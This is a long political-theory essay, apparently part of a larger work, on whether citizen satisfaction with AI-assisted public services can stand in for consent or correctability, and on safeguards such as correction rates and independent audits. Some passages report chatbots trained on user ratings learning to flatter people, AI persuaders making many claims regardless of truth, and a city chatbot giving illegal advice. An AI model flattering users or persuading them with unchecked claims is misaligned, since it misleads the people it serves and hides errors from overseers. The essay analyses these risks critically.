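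Approval can still count when a government causes it. An administrator who uses taxes to clean up the water supply raises his approval by using power, and deserves the increase. One who bans newspapers from reporting typhoid may raise his approval just as much without deserving it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested telling such cases apart by asking whether people would give up their belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Residents who learn that they like the administrator because of the clean water will probably go on liking him.

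A researcher could in principle test this by showing the banned typhoid reports to half of the residents, chosen at random. If 55% of that half approved of the administrator and 90% of the other half did, about 35 points of his approval would depend on the ban. The test might underestimate the effect, because people who have read only censored newspapers may not believe the reports. It would also miss influence that hides no facts, such as the chatbot that slowly persuades people to expect less.

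Greene and the political theorist Ilaria Cozzaglio reject Williams's principle. They argue that subjects' acceptance has moral weight even when power helped to produce it, provided that rulers act in line with the community's values and people see that they do. They also object that Williams can't consistently defend the principle, because he wanted to judge politics without importing moral rules from outside it. He would be importing such a rule if he said that it is wrong for rulers to influence beliefs, and assuming what he has to prove if he said that political authority by definition excludes such influence. They think he would struggle to show that a stable order fails as an order merely because its rulers encouraged support for it.

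Rossi answers that the problem with such approval is that it is unreliable evidence. A journal editor would be foolish to accept a paper because of a review its author had written, even if the author was honest and the paper was good. Rulers who shape what people believe about their rule are likewise judging themselves. They may still govern well, but their subjects' support is weak evidence of it. Rossi's example is apartheid South Africa, where historians and ethnographers could easily refute the official stories about ethnic origins.

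Rossi's reply is convincing about evidence, but it does not fully answer Greene, who values acceptance partly because it lets people live together with less force. Propaganda may also reduce the need for force. To object to propaganda, one has to think that people are entitled to the truth about their rulers, or to some control over them, as well as to a quiet life.

### Wanting only what you can get

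People can come to accept bad government without anybody deceiving them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have. He took the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. An islander who has never had a right of appeal may say he doesn't need one, even if the administrator never tried to persuade him of that. Williams's principle could miss this case because no ruler set out to produce the opinion.

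Elster separated adaptation from learning by asking what happens when people's options change and then change back. Suppose the island sets up an appeals tribunal for two years and then abolishes it. If residents who had been indifferent come to value it and still want it after it is gone, they probably learned something from using it. If they stop wanting it once it is gone, their preference seems to follow what is available. Either way, their earlier indifference was a poor reason for not having a tribunal.

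James found that bad news lowers people's expectations but not their standards, which is some evidence that people do not adapt so easily. But the islanders have lived without appeals all their lives, so the finding may not apply to them.

The idea is easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an opinion they dislike as an adaptation. An elderly man who says he prefers his small flat to a large house may be right about himself. Elster also distinguished adaptation from deliberately changing one's own wishes, as when someone learns to enjoy music after an injury ends her sporting career. Where possible, giving people the missing option and letting them decide is fairer than arguing about what they really want.

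### Elections that governments influence

Elected governments also shape the opinions that keep them in office. They run schools, fund broadcasters, advertise their achievements and sometimes cut taxes shortly before a vote. If acceptance produced by power doesn't count as consent, the consent given in elections seems doubtful too.

Part of the answer is that influence comes in degrees. Rossi does not expect anyone to remove it completely, and he leaves open how much is too much, but he thinks beliefs become less reliable as power becomes more unequal. A government that has to compete with opposition parties, independent newspapers and universities influences voters, but so do its critics. The administrator who controls every newspaper has no such competition. By this standard, an election authorises the governing party less if that party owns most of the television stations, which seems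 right.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure people use to express it. Pollsters choose the questions and the possible answers, for example, and electoral rules affect the result. If they are right, voters' choices are not disqualified merely because something shaped them. Citizens can still ask who chose the procedure and whether they can change it.

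Minimalists like Przeworski are least affected, since they never claimed that an election reveals what people truly want. For them, an election only has to let people remove the government, and people whom the government has misled for years may still do that when prices rise or a war goes badly. Pettit would add that elections are only one of the controls he asks for, and that a court can overturn a popular government's decisions.

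These replies fail if the government can use its influence to make sure it never loses. Engel writes that a democracy stays legitimate only while those in power could still be voted out. He also warns that a serious suspicion that someone had used AI to rig the vote would damage the democracy's input legitimacy. When the ruling party has no real chance of losing, an election can still measure the party's popularity, as the administrator's polls do, but voters cannot use the election to choose anyone else.

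## Could a government that pleases its citizens stop being correctable by them?

A government can escape correction without rigging elections or banning newspapers if citizens keep all their rights but use them less and less because services are pleasant and nothing seems wrong. Officials and software can certainly raise satisfaction without improving a service, but it is much less certain that contented citizens would then lose their power to correct the government.

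### Two sources of the worry

The French political thinker Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1840), thought that despotism in a democratic age would be unlike any before it. Roman emperors were violent towards a few people and left most people alone, partly because they lacked the information to manage everyone's affairs. Tocqueville imagined a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would provide for people's security and pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood. It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but its small, complicated rules would gradually wear down their will.

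Tocqueville thought a government that managed its citizens' lives for them could still hold elections. Citizens would give up their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. He much preferred this to an unelected despot, but he expected people who never decided small matters to become bad at choosing rulers, so he doubted the arrangement would last. Since he wrote, governments have taken over pensions, schools and much of health care, and many have stayed democratic. Generous services evidently don't make people incapable of governing themselves, at least when they helped win those services.

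*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments depend on them for taxes, soldiers and staff. Police officers can refuse an order, for example, and workers without schooling produce little to tax. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and replace the officials who might have refused orders. Elections and oversight boards would survive but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and to carry out those laws. The state might still look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and better services.

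Their historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is a better example of a government that pleases its citizens but can't be corrected by them, because many of them live comfortably on public salaries and cannot vote out the king. Norway is a counterexample. It had elections and courts before it found oil and has kept them, though it also still taxes wages heavily.

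A state that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to care about their satisfaction scores. It might keep pleasing them because doing so took few resources, or because nobody had changed the software's target. Citizens would then depend on the state's good habits, like the subjects of Pettit's kind ruler.

These scenarios need very capable AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, assume AI that can match people at every kind of decision. They worry that governments might use it to watch and control everyone, or that companies and other groups might use it to become too powerful to govern. Citizens could not correct a state that weak either,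 because a court order to pay a benefit has no effect unless someone carries it out.

### The argument in five steps

The argument about satisfaction scores needs less powerful AI. Some of its steps have more evidence than others:

1. Governments tune their services to satisfaction scores. (Partly true already.)
2. The cheapest ways to raise the scores include soothing people, lowering their expectations and discouraging complaints. (Good evidence that soothing and discouraging work, weak evidence for lowering expectations, and little about cost.)
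3. Officials and voters lose sight of the government's errors. (Evidence from particular agencies, but not for a whole state.)
4. People stop using appeals and protests, and these channels wither. (Conjecture.)
5. Elections record contentment that the state itself helped to produce. (Conjecture, with some evidence about persuasion.)

An argument like this can be plausible at every step and still probably be wrong. Suppose someone gives the first step a 90% chance and then, assuming each time that the earlier steps have happened, gives the others 80%, 60%, 40% and 40%. The chance of the whole sequence is:

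0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07

The same person would put the chance that the first three steps happen at 43%, and those steps would be harmful by themselves. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a woman's claim, she is worse off when nobody can see the error, even if elections work perfectly.

Governments have only begun to adjust services in response to satisfaction scores. Some American agencies judge their executives partly on customer experience. The British Government Digital Service, however, kept GOV.UK Chat's slower, more accurate answers even though faster ones pleased people more. Nobody has reported a government that adjusts its services automatically in response to ratings.

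There is stronger evidence on whether governments can raise satisfaction without improving service. Chatbots trained on people's ratings have learned to flatter them, and a longer trip to the complaints office in Chicago reduced signed complaints. However, telling people to expect less hardly raised satisfaction in most experiments. Good service can also save money. Online passport renewal apparently pleased applicants and may well have saved the State Department money. Governments are most tempted to soothe people when better service would be expensive and people wouldn't notice it, as when an office checks its decisions more carefully.

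Agencies can overlook serious errors for years, as they did with the delayed eye appointments in England and the crimes that police failed to record. Outsiders can find such errors, as these cases also show, but we can't tell from the known cases how many errors remain undiscovered.

AI could make errors harder for outsiders to find. A journalist can check a leaflet by reading one copy, because everyone gets the same text, but if a chatbot gives each person a different answer, she needs to see the conversations, which the AI companies behind America.gov do not keep.

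### Would unused channels wither?

The claim about appeals and protests is the weakest part of the argument. There is apparently no study of an appeals body or protest movement that declined because people had become satisfied. Such a decline is plausible, though. Suppose a tribunal has ten judges who each decide 100 appeals a year. Appeals fall from 1,000 to 200 a year, so the ministry keeps two judges. Then a faulty rule cuts people's benefits and 1,000 of them appeal at once. The last will wait five years, and many others will give up when they hear how long the queue is.

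Protest also depends on people discovering that they share a problem. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech research centre at Columbia University, builds on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together. One example is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families forced their way in, and after a decade the groups reached a compromise that most could accept.

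Suppose a benefits office miscalculates the rent allowance of 5,000 people. If each of them complains to a chatbot, which apologises and offers a small hardship payment, they may never learn that others were affected. They may all give the chatbot a good rating without ever coming together as a public to address the error.

For now, however, AI seems to be increasing the use of these channels, as in the German social courts, so overload may threaten the right of appeal sooner than contentment does. An agency that randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a clerk could learn more by counting their appeals as well as their complaints.

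### Pleased, but less in control

Citizens might notice that they are losing control even while they enjoy better service. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in an online experiment with 1,198 people in Britain, selected to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three descriptions of government work, covering tax returns, welfare claims and bail risk assessments. In each description, either officials or an AI system did the work, chosen at random.

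One AI version mentioned only benefits, such as faster tax refunds. Three others added a danger. In one, the office had dismissed so many experts that it could no longer manage without AI. In another, people could hardly challenge a decision, because AI also reviewed their objections and they had to sue before a person would look at the case. In the last, nobody knew how the AI reached its decisions. After each description, the participants said how far they agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions and that "anonymous forces" were making decisions about their lives:

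| Description | Average feeling of losing control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI, and the office cannot manage without it | 5.43 |
| AI, and people can hardly challenge it | 5.36 |
| AI, and nobody knows how it decides | 5.43 |

The description of AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of losing control by 0.36. A government that tracked only trust would have missed the second change and counted the result as a success. When the description also mentioned any of the three dangers, trust fell below its level with human officials, and between 66% and 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

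Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains make AI popular, so governments use more of it, and the public later learns about the dangers and turns against it. That backlash would hurt the government but help people correct it, since public anger often gets errors fixed. The five-step argument assumes instead that people never learn what they have lost.

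The experiment cannot show which is more likely, because the researchers told people about the dangers. In real life, somebody would have to discover them and convince the public. The descriptions were also rather loaded. They presented the human tax office as slow and prone to mistakes, so people may have been responding to speed rather than AI. The version about challenging decisions ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which almost nobody would welcome. The large effects are therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a slow loss of appeal rights in a service they like.

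### Could a state talk people round?

The claim about elections assumes that a state can influence what voters think, and AI may make this easier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI competed with human persuaders. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, those who talked to AI moved about 13 points towards its side. AI beat every group of human persuaders by four to eight points, including professional canvassers and champion debaters who had practised against it.

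AI persuaded people mainly by giving them more information, making about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. The claims didn't have to be true, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. If this also holds for public services, a chatbot that gave a woman twenty reasons for refusing her claim might convince her whether or not the refusal was right.

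In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, AI increased average donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

These experiments still fall well short of showing that a state could keep itself in office this way. The researchers paid people to have the conversations, and someone who wants to know when the bins go out won't discuss policy for 14 minutes. They also did not tell people whether their partner was human, while visitors to a government website know who runs it and can discount what they read. Finally, the experiments concerned opinions about policies, and it is harder to persuade someone that all is well when their pension has not arrived.

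The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a government chatbot had one such conversation with a fifth of voters ten months before an election, the average opinion of all voters would be only about 0.4 points higher on polling day.

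A state has an advantage over the researchers, however, because the same people use its chatbot year after year. The state could have the chatbot raise a subject in the week before a vote, when the effect would be close to its peak. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Opposition parties could use the same technology, but they would not have the regular contact with citizens that a state gets from running services such as passport renewal.

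### Why a state is not a chatbot

A chatbot can learn to flatter its users when their ratings outweigh its other rewards. Most parts of a government have goals other than pleasing citizens. Auditors gain nothing when passport applicants are happy, and tax inspectors can't do their job and please everyone. But a shared chatbot such as America.gov could reduce this variety of goals, since a change to its instructions could affect what people hear about hundreds of agencies.

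Rival parties and newspapers have reasons to look for errors, while nobody interrupts a conversation with a chatbot to contradict it. Tocqueville trusted the press more than parliaments to protect people's independence, because it let one isolated person appeal to the whole nation. He also valued courts, which have to consider a complaint however weak the person who brings it. But he noted that courts never volunteer their help, so they cannot help a woman who thanks the clerk for a wrong decision and goes home.

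Tocqueville also defended formalities, which he thought democratic peoples despised for causing delay. He argued that the delay protects the weak by slowing the ruler down and giving people time to look around. A refusal letter that gives reasons and explains how to appeal is such a formality. It takes longer to read than a friendly message and reminds people that they have lost, so a team that tested each sentence for its effect on satisfaction might well delete the paragraph about appeals without meaning any harm.

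The most important difference may be that people feel many of a government's failures, whatever its chatbot tells them. Soothing answers will not hide a closed hospital or a stopped pension for long. Small losses are easier to hide. If an office underpays 10,000 people by £5 a month, it withholds £600,000 a year, and perhaps nobody notices. If it wrongly stops all payments to 50 people, at least some of them will go to a lawyer or a newspaper. The five-step argument is therefore much stronger for small, scattered errors than for disasters.

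### Are elections just another satisfaction score?

One objection to the whole argument is that elections already measure satisfaction, and do it rather badly. The retrospective theory of voting holds that elections produce good government because voters keep officials who perform well and remove those who don't. But *Blind Retrospection* (Achen and Bartels, 2004) found that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2005), Achen and Bartels say that voters forget most of their experience and judge by how they feel about recent events, and they compare elections to a game of musical chairs.

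The shark result has not held up well. *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic evidence that attacks affect the vote. The original finding, from New Jersey in 1916, also shrank when the researchers changed the method of analysis. For other disasters, some studies find that voters punish officials indiscriminately, while others find that voters take the relief effort into account (Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020, *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections*).

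If voters' memories are as short as Achen and Bartels think, a government could gain by pleasing people just before polling day. An Econlib writer asked why, in that case, leaders had not borrowed enormous sums to buy votes, and why the American national debt was about 65% of GDP at the end of 2004 rather than nearer 1,000%. Perhaps voters remember more than Achen and Bartels think, or perhaps leaders fear lenders and have some conscience. Either would limit how far a government can go in buying contentment.

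Even if voters were as forgetful as Achen and Bartels claim, an election could still remove a government, which a survey cannot do. New ministers can open their predecessors' files and have little reason to hide what they find. Suppose voters choose so carelessly that every government has a 50% chance of losing each election. With an election every four years, a government will lose office after eight years on average. If pleasant services cut that chance to 10%, the average rises to 40 years. Elections would still take place on time, but errors could stay hidden five times as long.

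Careless voters might also keep governments correctable by accident. If they really punish governments for droughts, no government can be sure of winning, even if citizens like its chatbot. Loyal voters are also harder to win over with good services. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of course notes, describes a third theory that Achen and Bartels discuss, in which people vote for the party that represents their group, whatever the government's policies or competence. If that theory is right, better passport offices would change few votes.

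Elections also differ from satisfaction scores in who controls them. An agency usually writes its own survey, chooses whom to ask and decides what to do about the answers. Elections aren't mainly meant to measure satisfaction, and they do it poorly, but an honest one includes people who never use the service, gives the government's opponents weeks to publicise its errors, and binds the loser.

### Good service may bring people in

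Good service could also make citizens more willing to correct their government. Someone who waits two hours at the benefits office and gets nowhere may decide that complaining is pointless. Someone who gets a quick, clear answer learns that officials respond, and has more time to attend a council meeting. The Boston residents who received photographs of repairs, for instance, went on to report more problems.

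Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, think that AI could help far more people discuss public decisions. Citizens' assemblies, which debate an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members, because they need trained facilitators, venues and payments for participants. Language models could summarise thousands of contributions, translate between languages and help people put their views into words. This would particularly help people who work shifts or lack confidence. But Enríquez and colleagues warn that satisfaction can conflict with good discussion, because users may prefer agreement to challenge. A government that judged its discussion website by users' ratings could end up with a pleasant site where nobody changed their mind.

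The evidence so far concerns participation closely tied to a service, such as reporting a broken streetlight, which is different from opposing a mayor. The Danish parents who became more willing to answer a survey were apparently no more likely to vote.

Lower participation is not always a loss either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes 46 Islamic centres and community groups, 500 childcare centres, churches and rural organisers. In 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation, although the bills' supporters had only a one-seat majority in the state senate. If the new laws work, some members may have less to campaign about and stop coming to meetings. They would still know one another and how to organise, so they could start again if the state cut the childcare money. People who have only dealt with the state alone,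 through a chatbot, would first have to find each other.

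## How can satisfaction data be used without standing in for consent?

A government can use satisfaction scores without mistaking them for consent if it also knows how many errors it makes and how many it reverses. Several safeguards would help, though most cost money and determined officials could evade any of them.

### A better score and fewer corrections

Suppose a benefits agency makes 20,000 decisions a year. Independent reviewers check a random sample and find 5% wrong in both years, so the agency makes about 1,000 errors each year. The most useful figure to set beside its satisfaction score is:

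correction rate = errors reversed ÷ errors made

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | 78 | 86 |
| Errors, estimated from the audit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 300 | 150 |
| Correction rate | 30% | 15% |
| Errors left standing | 700 | 850 |

The agency made as many mistakes as before but corrected half as many. A minister who saw only the satisfaction scores and the appeals would probably conclude that decisions had improved.

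The agency can learn more by splitting the rate into the share of errors that people appeal against and the share of those appeals that succeed. If people appealed against 400 errors in the first year and 200 in the second, and won three-quarters of their appeals in both years, the tribunal is working as before. Either something is putting people off appealing, or the errors got smaller and fewer people thought them worth an appeal. Reviewers should also record how much money each error involved, so that the agency can tell which. If people appealed against 400 errors in both years but won fewer appeals in the second, the tribunal has become harder to convince.

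The correction rate also has weaknesses. People who receive too much money rarely appeal, so if 400 of the 1,000 errors favoured the claimant, the rate for the other 600 fell from 50% to 25%. An agency could also raise its rate by granting every appeal, including unfounded ones, so the reviewers should also check some of the reversals.

The sample must also be large enough. If reviewers checked 400 decisions and found 5% wrong, the true number of errors across all decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 570 to 1,430. With a sample of 2,000, the range narrows to about 800 to 1,200. Checking that many at an hour each would take one reviewer a little over a year.

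### Measurement the agency cannot edit

An agency that runs its own survey can leave out any figure that embarrasses it. Bevan and Hood described the patchy checking of performance figures in English health care as an "audit hole". They wanted something like the Office of Performance Data that Robert Behn, an American scholar of public management, had proposed in 2001. Under that arrangement, a benefits agency would hand over its raw records and a list of claimants, and an outside body would choose the questions, draw the sample and publish the results on a fixed date.

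Crime recording in England and Wales offers some encouragement. It improved greatly in the decade after the 2014 inspection, probably because the forces knew that the inspectors would come back, though other things may have contributed.

An outside body is less useful if it never visits the places it checks. The Healthcare Commission, which took over the auditing of English health data from the Audit Commission, had no staff based in hospitals, and Bevan and Hood expected this to widen the gap in auditing. An outside body also has to measure the right things. Bevan and Hood cite research by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult critical care, so even honest ratings would not have helped a patient judge that care.

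An outside body's independence can also fail under pressure, as the dispute over Social Security's telephone audit suggests. The body could let agencies comment on a draft, but publish their comments and list every measure it removed, with the reason. A government can still cut the body's budget or dismiss its head. A second survey also costs money and tries people's patience, so it would be better to replace the agency's main survey than to add another.

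### Counting the people who gave up

A satisfaction percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many people it is a share of. Suppose 1,000 people start a claim online, 600 finish it, 120 of those answer the survey and 96 say they are satisfied. The agency can report 80% satisfaction, but the figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9.6%, if everyone else was dissatisfied, to 97.6%, if everyone else was satisfied.

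Publishing all four numbers would cost very little, since the agency's software probably records most of them already. Finding out what the others think takes telephone calls. If interviewers reached a sample of the 400 who gave up and found 30% satisfied, and a sample of the 480 who finished without answering and found 70% satisfied, the estimate for everyone would be:

(96 + 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 480) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 55%

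Operational figures need the same treatment. In GAO's review, 22 of the 37 American providers said they collected data on the average time people took to complete their priority services. The average is useful, but like Social Security's average wait, it leaves out people who gave up, so a form that becomes too confusing for the slowest applicants to finish can appear quicker.

An agency could defeat this safeguard by starting its count of claimants later, for example at the second page of the form, which would exclude everyone who left at the first. The outside body should therefore set the definitions and, whenever it changes one, publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a year.

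### Checks that nobody can prepare for

Bevan and Hood argued that an assessment's method should be public in advance and its results public afterwards, but that officials should not know every detail while they are being assessed. They compared this to a lottery, in which players can inspect how the draw works without knowing which numbers will come up.

The benefits agency's overseers could publish 20 measures in January and draw five at random in December to judge the year. Suppose that massaging one figure costs a manager 10 in effort and earns him 30 if that figure counts. When he knows that it will count, he gains 20. When it has a one-in-four chance, he loses 2.5 on average:

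0.25 × 30 − 10 = −2.5

The draw reduces the reward for honest work on a single measure by just as much, so it favours work that improves many measures at once, such as training staff or fixing the software.

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients, is an extreme example of why secrecy matters. A statistical method later applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would have kept the number of deaths below the method's threshold if he had known it.

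The evidence on surprise inspections is less encouraging. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* cites a Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues in which unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. Perhaps hospitals cannot hide much in the weeks before an announced visit, or inspectors look mainly at things that change slowly. The trial did not examine whether unannounced inspections changed how staff behaved the rest of the time. After its own trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice inspections compulsory for all hospitals.

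Another advantage of visits is that staff can talk to the inspectors. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where an employee gave the inspectors a useful tip-off on nearly every visit.

An agency cannot prepare its files for a random audit of decisions, because it has filed the papers before anyone picks the case. However, reviewers see only the file, so a decision may look correct even if a clerk wrote down the wrong income. Reviewers should therefore telephone some of the claimants and ask whether the facts are right.

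Agencies can also send testers. *Unannounced standardized patients* (Zabar, Hanley and colleagues, 2014) describes training people to pose as patients and assess the medical assistants, the doctor and how easily they could find their way around the clinic. Doing this in a benefits office takes clerks' time away from real claimants, but testing a chatbot doesn't. According to Gordon, New York's MyCity chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and businesses that they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. Someone with a list of 50 city rules might have found these mistakes in an afternoon. The testers would need new questions every month, or engineers would end up fixing only the answers to the old ones.

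### Keeping ratings out of AI training

If a government trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the chatbot may learn to please users in ways that harm them, as the experiments with simulated users showed. The ratings also become less informative, for the same reason that Shipman's figures would have. It is safer to use ratings to find faults and never as a reward.

Engineers can break this rule without training anything. If they write ten versions of a chatbot's instructions and keep the one with the best ratings, they have optimised for ratings by hand. Suppose they have three versions:

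| | Correct answers | Refusals that mention the right to appeal | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 91% | 97% | 74% |
| Version B | 88% | 60% | 83% |
| Version C | 92% | 98% | 55% |

A team that chose by satisfaction would release B. Suppose instead that a version must answer at least 90% of questions correctly, mention appeals in at least 95% of refusals and satisfy at least 65% of users. Only A passes. C is the most accurate, but its low rating is a good reason to read its conversations, which may be too long or too technical to follow. The satisfaction score is useful here because it can block a version, but scoring above 65% gives a version no advantage.

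This rule has drawbacks. Some people who would have enjoyed a friendlier version get a plainer one, and the team loses an easy way to learn. If the minimum score is 65%, a team stuck at 63% might add a little flattery to reach it. A government that buys its model also cannot undo the model's earlier training. The makers of the models behind America.gov, for example, presumably used people's ratings at some stage. Agencies can at least test such models for sycophancy before using them, for instance by having a tester insist on a wrong answer.

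### Accuracy or tone?

When a chatbot's rating goes up, an agency can find out why by changing the content and the tone separately. It needs four versions, and it shows each to a random quarter of the people in the test. The results might be:

| Satisfied users | Old tone | Friendlier tone |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 70% | 77% |
| Corrected answers | 72% | 79% |

Satisfaction rises by nine points from the worst version to the best. Seven of those come from the friendlier tone and two from the corrections.

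The effect of tone is also much easier to detect than the effect of accuracy. The agency would need about 1,200 ratings in total to have a good chance of detecting a seven-point difference, but about 15,000 to detect a two-point one, which is roughly the number of questions people asked GOV.UK Chat in its first seven weeks. A team that runs small, quick tests will therefore learn a great deal about tone and almost nothing about whether users value accuracy. It should measure accuracy directly, by having experts check the answers.

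The agency should run this test with paid volunteers and invented cases, because it would be wrong to give real claimants answers it knows are mistaken. Volunteers have less at stake, so they are probably more forgiving of errors than someone waiting for rent money. Tone and content are also hard to separate completely. "We can't pay this just yet" is friendlier than "We have refused your claim", but it means something different. The volunteers should therefore explain afterwards what the agency decided and what they could do about it.

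### A person who can change the decision

Anyone who asks a chatbot for an employee should, within a stated time, reach one who has the authority to change the result. This helps people whose problem does not fit the options on the screen. It also gives the agency a second source of information about what the chatbot gets wrong.

The cost of letting chatbot users speak to a clerk depends on how many ask. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and 5% of them lead to 15 minutes with a clerk, the agency needs 1,250 hours of clerks' time a month, or about ten people. At 10%, it needs about twenty. The easiest way to cut this cost is to hide the button for reaching a clerk, or to let the queue grow until people stop waiting.

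The agency should publish how many people ask to speak to a clerk instead of the chatbot, how many reach one, how long they wait, and how often the clerk changes the outcome. It should publish the last figure alongside an audit of a random sample of the same cases. If clerks change one result in 200, either the chatbot is nearly always right or the clerks are only reading out what is on their screens, and the audit would show which.

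### Explanations, appeals and the EU AI Act

People can hardly challenge a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives them some help with this, but in stages. Legislators changed the timetable in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). "High-risk" systems are those used where mistakes could seriously harm people.

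| What the Act provides | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive AI techniques | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Right to complain to a national regulator | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | Apparently since 2 August 2026, but perhaps with little effect before December 2027 |
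| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as policing and access to essential services | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are likely to, so it probably would not apply to a chatbot that talks people out of small claims. The duty to identify AI systems extends to chatbots that an organisation builds under its own name, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). That duty does not give anyone the right to speak to a person instead.

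The right to an explanation is the most relevant. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person can ask the body that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Any right to have the decision reversed would come from other laws.

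The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but it did not postpone this right. A claimant who asks for an explanation in early 2027 might therefore be told that no system counts yet. Software already in use may stay outside the rules for longer, since older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply unless someone significantly changes their design.

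The right to complain is also limited, because the regulator has to take complaints into account in its supervision but the Act does not promise the complainant any remedy. Several countries had still not appointed all the authorities they needed when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its account, after the Omnibus had appeared.

Explanations on request also miss people who don't suspect a mistake. A refusal letter that gives the reasons and the route to appeal reaches everyone. In the invented agency, if each appeal costs £200 to hear, going back from 200 well-founded appeals to 400 would cost £40,000 and correct another 150 errors, or about £270 each. The agency would also have to hear more unfounded appeals. It could technically comply with the rule by using a stock phrase such as "your claim did not meet the criteria", so reviewers should ask whether a claimant could tell from the letter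 which fact to dispute.

### Which decisions should satisfaction guide?

Satisfaction data should count most in decisions that users understand well, that mainly affect users and that an agency can easily reverse. Decisions about opening hours, forms and wording usually qualify. If most applicants get stuck on one question in a form, the office should rewrite that question without holding a vote.

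Satisfaction data should count for very little in deciding who is entitled to a benefit, whom the police stop or what the government taxes. These decisions set people's interests against each other, and surveys miss many of the people affected. If a new rule excludes 300 people from a benefit, the agency will survey the 9,000 who still get it. Elected representatives should make such rules, because voters can remove them. Courts should decide whether an official has applied a rule lawfully to a particular person, even if few others share her complaint.

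Public deliberation can help where voters know little about a question. Research reviewed in *Position* finds that people who take part in structured discussions learn more about the issue and are more willing to accept results they dislike if they think the process was fair. A satisfaction score cannot show this acceptance, because it mostly records whether people liked what they got. *Position* recommends keeping language models "at arm's length from formal democratic decision-making", although they could help people understand an issue or put their views into words. It also warns that summaries written by language models often underrepresent minority views, so a council that read only the summary of a public hearing might miss the most important objection.

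Evanston, Illinois, tried a modest form of this in 2022. New health data showed that life expectancy in the Fifth Ward, a mostly Black neighbourhood that lenders had historically avoided, was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the data, the city invited residents to "data walks", where they could examine it, add what they knew and discuss the consequences. Gordon reports that residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem. There was no similar neighbourhood without data walks for comparison, but other cities could test the idea cheaply.

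### Who draws the line?

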